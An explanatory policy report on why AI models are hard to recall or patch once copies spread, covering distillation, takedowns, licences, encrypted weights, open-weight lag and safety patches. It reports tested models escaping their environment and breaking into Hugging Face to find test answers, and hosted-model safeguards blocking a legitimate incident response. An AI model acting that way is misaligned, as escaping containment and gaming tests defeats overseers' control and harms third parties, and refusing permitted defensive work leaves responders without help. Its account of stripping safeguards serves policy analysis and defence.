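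These figures show why banning accounts is a weak defence. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 per account, so the distiller loses little when one account is banned. Anthropic's risk report defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk abilities such as coding or hacking. If each exchange counts as a transcript, about 15 average accounts would reach that number. A banned company also keeps the answers it has saved and the model it has trained on them.

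A model distilled from another doesn't automatically get the original's safeguards. The new model's developer can leave refusals out of the training data, and the original's classifiers stay on the original developer's computers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a related warning from White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, who said in April that distillation could remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers politically neutral.

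Some of the named companies publish their models' weights, including Moonshot with Kimi K2 and Z.ai with GLM-5.3. Abilities taken from a hosted American model could therefore reach anyone who downloads a Chinese one. It is not publicly known how much distillation contributed to either model.

A developer can try to make its model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, it also has a smaller model shorten much of what Claude writes between steps of a task. When Anthropic tested these measures by training models on the resulting transcripts, the models gained clearly less ability in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the measures "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get around them. Like account bans, they came too late for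 answers that other companies had already collected.

### Takedowns

After the LLaMA leak, Meta asked websites to remove copies of the model and tools for downloading it. A takedown request can work against a single website, because the site's owner controls its servers and usually wants to avoid a legal dispute. But people were sharing LLaMA through BitTorrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file pass parts of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down. Removing a link only made the model harder for newcomers to find.

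Altered copies are harder to detect than exact ones. A website can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so a simple search for the original fingerprint will miss even a slightly fine-tuned copy. Casper and colleagues list better ways to trace a model's origin among the field's open problems.

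The number of altered models also limits what removal can achieve. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 altered models in July, and described the removal of one of them. Removing one model from so many makes little difference to someone who just wants a model that doesn't refuse. It can matter more if the model is unusually capable or dangerous and few people have downloaded it yet.

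Takedowns mainly affect hosting sites and people who would use a model only if it were easy to find. They don't affect a thief who never posts the weights or anyone who downloaded the model before its removal.

### Licences

Some model licences allow a form of recall. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 let the company end the agreement if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. A large business might well comply, since Meta could pursue its assets in court. But Meta would first have to find out about the breach, and it would have trouble confirming that the business had deleted every copy.

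Other licences rule out a recall. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that gives anyone who follows its terms permanent, irrevocable copyright permission. If OpenAI discovered a serious fault in the model, it could ask users to stop using it but could not withdraw their permission. Developers choose such licences because businesses are reluctant to build products on a model they might lose the right to use.

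The researchers behind Vicuna, the open-weight model that Zou and colleagues used to develop their attacks, show how a licence can influence careful users. They had built Vicuna by fine-tuning LLaMA, and Meta's terms did not allow them to republish its weights. At first, they therefore published only the differences between the two models. Users had to get LLaMA separately and add the differences to it:

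Vicuna's weights = LLaMA's weights + published differences.

The researchers respected Meta's terms, but the arrangement worked just as well for people who had the leaked copy.

A thief has never agreed to a licence, so the developer can't sue for breach of one. It could sue for theft of trade secrets if it could identify the thief and bring the case in a country whose courts would enforce the judgment. A lawsuit is unlikely to help against a foreign intelligence service.

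### A recall order under EU law

Governments can force a developer to act. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

An order of this kind would work well on a hosted model. The US suspension of Fable 5 relied on a different law, but it showed that a developer can cut off every user when a government intervenes. For an open-weight model, the provider could remove the download, publish a warning and ask companies that had built products on the model to stop using it. Companies operating in Europe would have good reason to comply, especially if regulators could also act against their products.

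However, the order goes to the provider, which has no control over the copies. A hobbyist may never hear about the recall, a criminal can ignore it, and a company outside Europe may have no legal duty to follow it. If someone has stolen the model, the developer can only report what it knows. An order could therefore remove a model from many legitimate products while leaving it with the people most likely to misuse it.

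The order could still be worthwhile. If the danger is a fault that harms ordinary users, as with the GPT-4o update, most of the benefit comes from reaching those users. But the people the order doesn't reach matter most when the danger is deliberate misuse.

### Weights that need a key

Recall would be more reliable if a copied model could not run without the developer's permission. A developer can try to arrange this by encrypting the weights and tying them to protected hardware, an approach known as confidential computing. It works roughly as follows:

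1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to a customer's data centre.
2. The customer's processor produces a signed report that identifies the hardware and the software it is running.
3. The developer's server checks the report and, if everything is in order, sends a key.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the customer's own staff are not supposed to be able to read.

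If the key expires regularly, the developer can recall the model by refusing to renew it. The copy holder then loses two of the main advantages of having a copy, because the model can't stay offline indefinitely and extra copies of the encrypted file are useless without a key. In effect, the developer keeps the kind of control it has over a hosted model, even though the model runs on someone else's machine.

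The method suits cloud companies and large customers who run a closed model under contract. It also protects against a thief who copies only the encrypted file. It can't help once anyone has an unencrypted copy. A developer has to use unencrypted weights during training, so an intruder who reaches them then may bypass the protection completely.

The hardware can fail too. Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted secret keys from protected processors by attaching equipment to its memory. A criminal who breaks in over the internet can't do this, but a state that controls the data centre might. An attacker who extracts the weights once can then share them without the lock.

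A hardware lock also conflicts with the purpose of an open release. People download open weights to inspect, alter and run a model without asking anyone. If the developer can switch off every copy, users depend on the developer almost as much as with a hosted model.

Developers who plan to publish a model's weights have a simpler way to stay able to recall it for longer: they can first give people limited access without releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss this approach, called staged deployment. If early users find a serious fault, the developer can fix it or cancel the release while it still controls every copy.

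## What does patching still achieve once copies are in circulation?

Developers keep patching hosted models even when attackers have copies, and this still limits how long each jailbreak works on the hosted model. Suppose a user of a hosted model finds a new jailbreak every 30 days and the developer blocks each one two days later. The user then has a working jailbreak about 7% of the time, or 24 days a year. Someone who searches at the same speed on a copy also waits 30 days for the first jailbreak, but can then use it for the other 335 days of the year and indefinitely after that.

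An open-weight model also has many holders, and only one of them has to succeed. If each of 500 holders has a 1% chance of removing a safeguard, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰,

or about 99%. That person can then post the altered model for everyone else. Cutting each holder's chance to 0.1% brings the figure down to 39%, but with 5,000 holders it is back at 99%. Real holders don't work independently, because they read the same research and use the same tools. All of them may fail against a safeguard that no known method removes, but once somebody publishes a method that works, most of them can use it.

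The value of keeping an attacker out of the hosted model 93% of the time depends on what else the attacker can use in the meantime.

### The limit set by the best unpatched copy

An attacker who can't get help from a patched model can ask an unpatched one. The most that a patch can take away from the attacker is therefore

capability of the hosted model − capability of the best unpatched copy the attacker can get.

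If an attacker's copy is at least as capable as the hosted model, patching the hosted model takes nothing away from them. A copy may be good at hacking and poor at biology, so a developer would have to make this comparison separately for each kind of misuse. The comparison also depends on the attacker, because someone who has just stolen the hosted model's weights has an equally capable copy, while most others have to make do with open-weight models.

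Anthropic made a similar comparison when it found that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5. Eight other models produced the same exploit demonstration. Seven were hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which could block the technique on them. The eighth was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and nobody can block the technique on copies already in circulation.

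Anthropic's new classifier did not stop an attacker willing to run Kimi K2.7 from doing these tasks, and it gave honest programmers more false alarms. The patch may still have been worth making, because Fable 5 was more capable overall than Kimi K2.7 and someone might have extended the technique to requests that only Fable 5 could handle. The security benefit came from guarding against that possibility rather than from blocking what the Amazon researchers had obtained.

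Anthropic and its partners are developing a scale for rating jailbreaks, and the current draft gives a jailbreak a lower score if existing tools can do the same thing. A jailbreak's score should therefore fall as open-weight models improve, even if the jailbreak doesn't change. One that calls for an emergency response in June might justify only a routine fix by December.

The limit can move quickly, as it has in hacking. Anthropic announced the restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, and by about the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it in the Chrome test. By that measure, restricting access to Mythos Preview kept its abilities from the public for less than five months.

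### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models usually take to match the best closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a general index of ability, then counts the days from that model's release to the day the open model's weights became public. At launch, several leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026.

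Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a group that tracks AI progress, includes estimates for both general ability and hacking. The hacking estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using short exercises and simulated attacks on whole networks. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 sets of tests, compared results on public questions with results on questions the testers keep private.

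| Estimate | What it covers | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability on 3 December 2026 | 93 days for the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 for the best American model, Amazon Ergo |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
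| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 sets of tests | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The larger gap on private tests may mean that developers of open-weight models prepare more for public tests, which would make their models look better on those tests than they are. The gap also grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later.

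If a patch blocks an ability today, an attacker who relies on open-weight models may therefore get it within about three to ten months. The wait for hacking abilities seems to have shortened. But AISI cautions that its results don't show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large improvements that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

A cheaper model also lets an attacker make more attempts. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

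The same delays limit how long a stolen model gives the thief an advantage. If somebody stole the best publicly available model today, and open-weight developers kept up their pace, other attackers could download something about as good next year. The thief would have a longer lead with an unreleased model. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score in private well before they sell a model that can, and his figures don't count that time.

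### Using the delay

A delay of a few months helps only if defenders use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy specialist Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer", during which people can see what the best models do and prepare for when attackers can do the same.

Toner was arguing against the idea that governments should indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading. The best models cost more and more to train, but the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. What takes a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. A fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, remains dangerous however far the leading models advance.

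A government trying to prevent anyone from gaining that ability would have to monitor more people and smaller computers every year. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

Patches to hosted models help create the buffer between when defenders get new abilities and when most attackers do. If anyone could easily jailbreak the best model on the day of its release, attackers would get its new abilities at the same time as defenders. A developer that blocks most jailbreaks within days makes most attackers wait for an equivalent open-weight model, and the patches only need to work until defenders are ready.

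Software is the clearest example of how defenders can use the time. A copy keeps its abilities, but it has fewer flaws to find as owners fix them. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Once the makers fix a vulnerability and users install the patch, GLM-5.3 can't exploit it on those users' machines.

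In biology, defenders can't patch people's bodies as they would a browser, but they can make it harder to turn a model's answer into a weapon. One of Toner's suggestions is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism, so an attacker with a copy of the model and good instructions might still be unable to get the material. The check works the same way whether the advice came from a patched model, a stolen one or a textbook, although an attacker may be able to find a supplier that doesn't screen.

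Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, and planning how to recover from a major cyberattack. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the work needed. All of them take time. A hospital that needs a year to replace its vulnerable equipment gets only part of the benefit of a six-month buffer.

### Why copies may not age quickly

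Old copies become less dangerous only if defences improve faster than the copies do. But copy holders can improve an old model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss with a web browser. Toner acknowledges this problem and warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer, because attackers would already have the copies.

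Holders can also replace an old copy with a better one, so the best model available to attackers keeps improving even though each file stays the same. For example, someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could switch to GLM-5.3 in August and perhaps to Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Skilled attackers have long used published fixes as hints about flaws, and a copied model can now do much of that work for them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI studied the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published in a program's source code and when it reaches users' machines. They tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser, whose code is public, and gave it only information available when each version came out.

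GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer. Each successful attack took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any of the companies hosting it refused.

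There are reasons not to read too much into the low price. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome and produced no successful attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, the browser's maker, which fixed it in its 27 October release. That fix should make similar attacks harder, which is a small example of a copied model losing some of its usefulness.

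Even so, the result weakens the idea that fixing more flaws automatically makes a copy less dangerous. A defender who uses a new model to find and fix thousands of flaws also publishes thousands of hints for people with older models. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the wait before users receive them. Updating quickly is becoming part of the defence against copied AI models, and software makers can do it without help from the models' developers.

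Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that on 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But the lack of public attributions is limited evidence, since investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, if any.

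Later that month, many critical software flaws were disclosed in a wave that some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also saw signs that the response was working, because more people and money were going into repairs, although emergency responders were under strain. He expected the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. The disclosures alone don't show how much harm open-weight models did, because defenders also use AI to find flaws and closed models can find them too.

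### Patches for people who want them

A company that uses an open-weight model to answer customers' questions doesn't want it to insult them or give dangerous advice, so it will often install a fix that is easy to use. Retraining a whole model isn't easy, and neither is switching to a new version that may behave differently in other ways.

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) proposed sending such companies a small file instead. A language model converts each piece of a request into a long list of numbers before processing it. The patch is 50 additional lists, which the operator's software places in front of every request. These lists don't correspond to real words, and the model's weights don't change.

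The developer starts with a faulty model and a safer one to imitate, then trains the patch in two stages:

1. Collect the safer model's answers to a range of requests, and adjust the patch until the faulty model tends to give the same answers.
2. Show the faulty model pairs of answers to the same request, one from each model, and adjust the patch to make the safer answer more likely. The researchers kept only pairs in which the safer answer was clearly better and also acceptable in its own right.

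The first stage looks for the patch P that minimises

−Σ log p(y | P, x),

where x is a request, y is the safer model's answer, and p is the probability that the faulty model gives that answer when the patch comes first. Using this stage alone made the model only slightly safer. Using only the second made it safer but damaged its writing, so the researchers combined them.

For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each list in the patch contains 4,096 numbers, so the whole patch has 204,800, about 0.003% as many as the model itself. A common method of fine-tuning with small add-on files needed about 200 times as many numbers as the patch for similar gains in safety.

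Arif and colleagues tested patches for abusive language, gender bias and harmful requests on several families of small open-weight models. The patched models came close to the safer models they were trained to imitate, and their writing was about as fluent as before. Instructing a model to give safe or unbiased answers did much less. The patches for abusive language also worked on a second set of prompts not used in training.

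The result is encouraging for reducing accidental harm, but the patch works only if the operator installs it and keeps it in place. Anyone can get the original model back by leaving the file out, which takes even less skill than removing refusals from the weights. This also helps honest operators, who can easily remove a patch that causes trouble.

If operators serving 80% of a model's users install a patch that prevents 90% of the harm from some fault, the total harm falls by 72%. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why a patch can be well worth publishing even if many operators ignore it. The calculation doesn't apply to attackers, who can look for an operator that didn't install the patch or run the old version themselves.

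Honest operators may also hesitate to install a patch. AISI says one benefit of open-weight models is that they provide a dependable base the developer can't change or withdraw. A company that chose an open-weight model for this reason will want to test any update first. Many companies also run fine-tuned versions, and a patch trained for the original model may not work as well on those. A developer could reach many users at once by persuading the large hosting services to install the patch.

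### What defenders gain from open copies

An attack in July 2026 showed why defenders may want a model that nobody else can control. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, with their refusals reduced, when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into the hosting site Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions from the attack and wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened (Afonin, 2026, *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*).

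Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, which had to include real attack commands and malicious code. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the job in hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive material from leaving the company.

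Hugging Face's investigators benefited from GLM-5.2's weak safeguards, including its willingness to help develop attacks. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, though still well behind the best closed American models. Afonin notes that CAISI also listed this willingness as a safety concern.

The case is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can get in defenders' way during an emergency, but weaker evidence that everyone needs access to a permissive model. A developer could approve security teams in advance and give them a hosted model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But that wouldn't help a team that hadn't applied before the attack, and even approved teams would have to send their sensitive data to another company. Afonin advises having a capable model ready on one's own computers before an incident.

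Most uses of open-weight models are unrelated to security. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to identify cassava diseases offline. Researchers also need weights for some safety work, including some of AISI's.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that few countries have the computers to train a leading model. He cites research that found only 30 countries where public cloud services offered suitable processors. Without open-weight models, countries that can't train their own would have to send their data to foreign companies and accept those companies' rules. Gomes also expects restrictions to push people towards unofficial copies and less careful suppliers, which would make it harder for governments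 to see what they do.

Gomes's main evidence for this is the smuggling of AI chips after the US restricted their export. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth. This shows that buyers will evade controls on something they badly want, but the controls may still have helped, since smuggling is slower and more expensive than ordinary trade, and even a short delay could be useful to defenders. Gomes objects mainly to restrictions that offer people no alternative. He would prefer controls built into the hardware, which would face the same conflict with open use as encrypted weights.

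### Holding back the most dangerous models

Because nobody can reverse an open release, some people want to restrict the riskiest ones. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a tiered system in which developers publish a model's weights only after credible evidence that they can manage its risks. More dangerous models would stay hosted or go to a limited group. Özcan and colleagues accept that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by mid-2025, but argue that waiting for a disaster would be a harmful way to learn when a model is too dangerous to release openly.

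The disagreement is partly about who benefits more from a capable model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, who argues against releasing dangerous capabilities openly, considers this overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

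Delangue's point is strongest for organisations like his own, which had skilled staff and suitable computers when the attack came, and Papadatos's for the many organisations that have neither. Giving both sides the same model doesn't help them equally if one can use it tomorrow and the other needs a year. This is a good reason to delay the release of a model with new hacking abilities, even for people who think open models do more good than harm.

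Such a delay would affect few models, because a new open-weight model adds to the danger only if it can do something harmful that existing copies can't. Most releases, including speech models and tools for identifying crop diseases, don't meet that condition. Toner opposes trying to stop the spread of AI indefinitely but supports delays of this kind, and she values the months or years that now usually pass before an open equivalent appears.

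Getting every leading developer to wait is difficult. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models reportedly doesn't cover open ones. A developer that held back its weights for an extra six months could roughly double the buffer that AISI measured for hacking, but only if no competitor released an equally capable model first.
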